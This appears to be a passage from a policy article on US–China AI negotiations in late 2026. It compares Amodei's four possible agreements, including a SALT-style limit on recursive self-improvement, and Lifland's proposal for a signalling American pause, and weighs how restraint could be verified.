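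Their hope for verification also looks weaker in 2026 than it did in 2024. They expected a superintelligence project to be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to distinguish from civilian AI. But the companies that now use their AI systems to help build the next ones also sell AI to the public. States could still verify restraint, but they would need chip registers and inspectors inside commercial companies, which is closer to MIRI's plan than to watching one secret laboratory.

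### Where US–China talks stood in December 2026

According to Parekh, Amodei sees four possible agreements with Beijing, each harder than the one before. One is modeled on the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their nuclear missiles.

| Possible agreement | Amodei's view | Announced by early December |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on using AI for biological weapons | Feasible | Only general talks on AI risks |
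| Testing before release, through a global standards body | Hard to enforce | Bessent expects an exchange of testing methods, which China's summary did not mention |
| A speed limit on recursive self-improvement, on the SALT model | On the edge of possible | Nothing |
| A full pause | Unlikely any time soon | Nothing |

Amodei welcomed the incident channel that Trump and Xi had set up, which would fit the first stage of MIRI's plan. But neither government had offered to slow its own developers. According to Parekh's summary of the September debate, Washington and Beijing both handed the decision about slowing down back to the companies.

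Amodei and Lifland disagree about how to get further. Amodei would keep the chip controls in place during talks and considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If China clearly meant to race regardless, American companies would resume research, as slowly as they could without falling behind.

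Under the formula, a three-month American pause meant as a signal would use up roughly a third to a half of a six-to-nine-month lead if China ignored it. The United States could do this once, and perhaps twice, but each pause would leave less time for a slowdown within the democracies. The signal would also work only if China could see the pause, and China has no inspectors in American data centres. Trump and Xi could discuss access for inspectors at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, though neither government has said it will.
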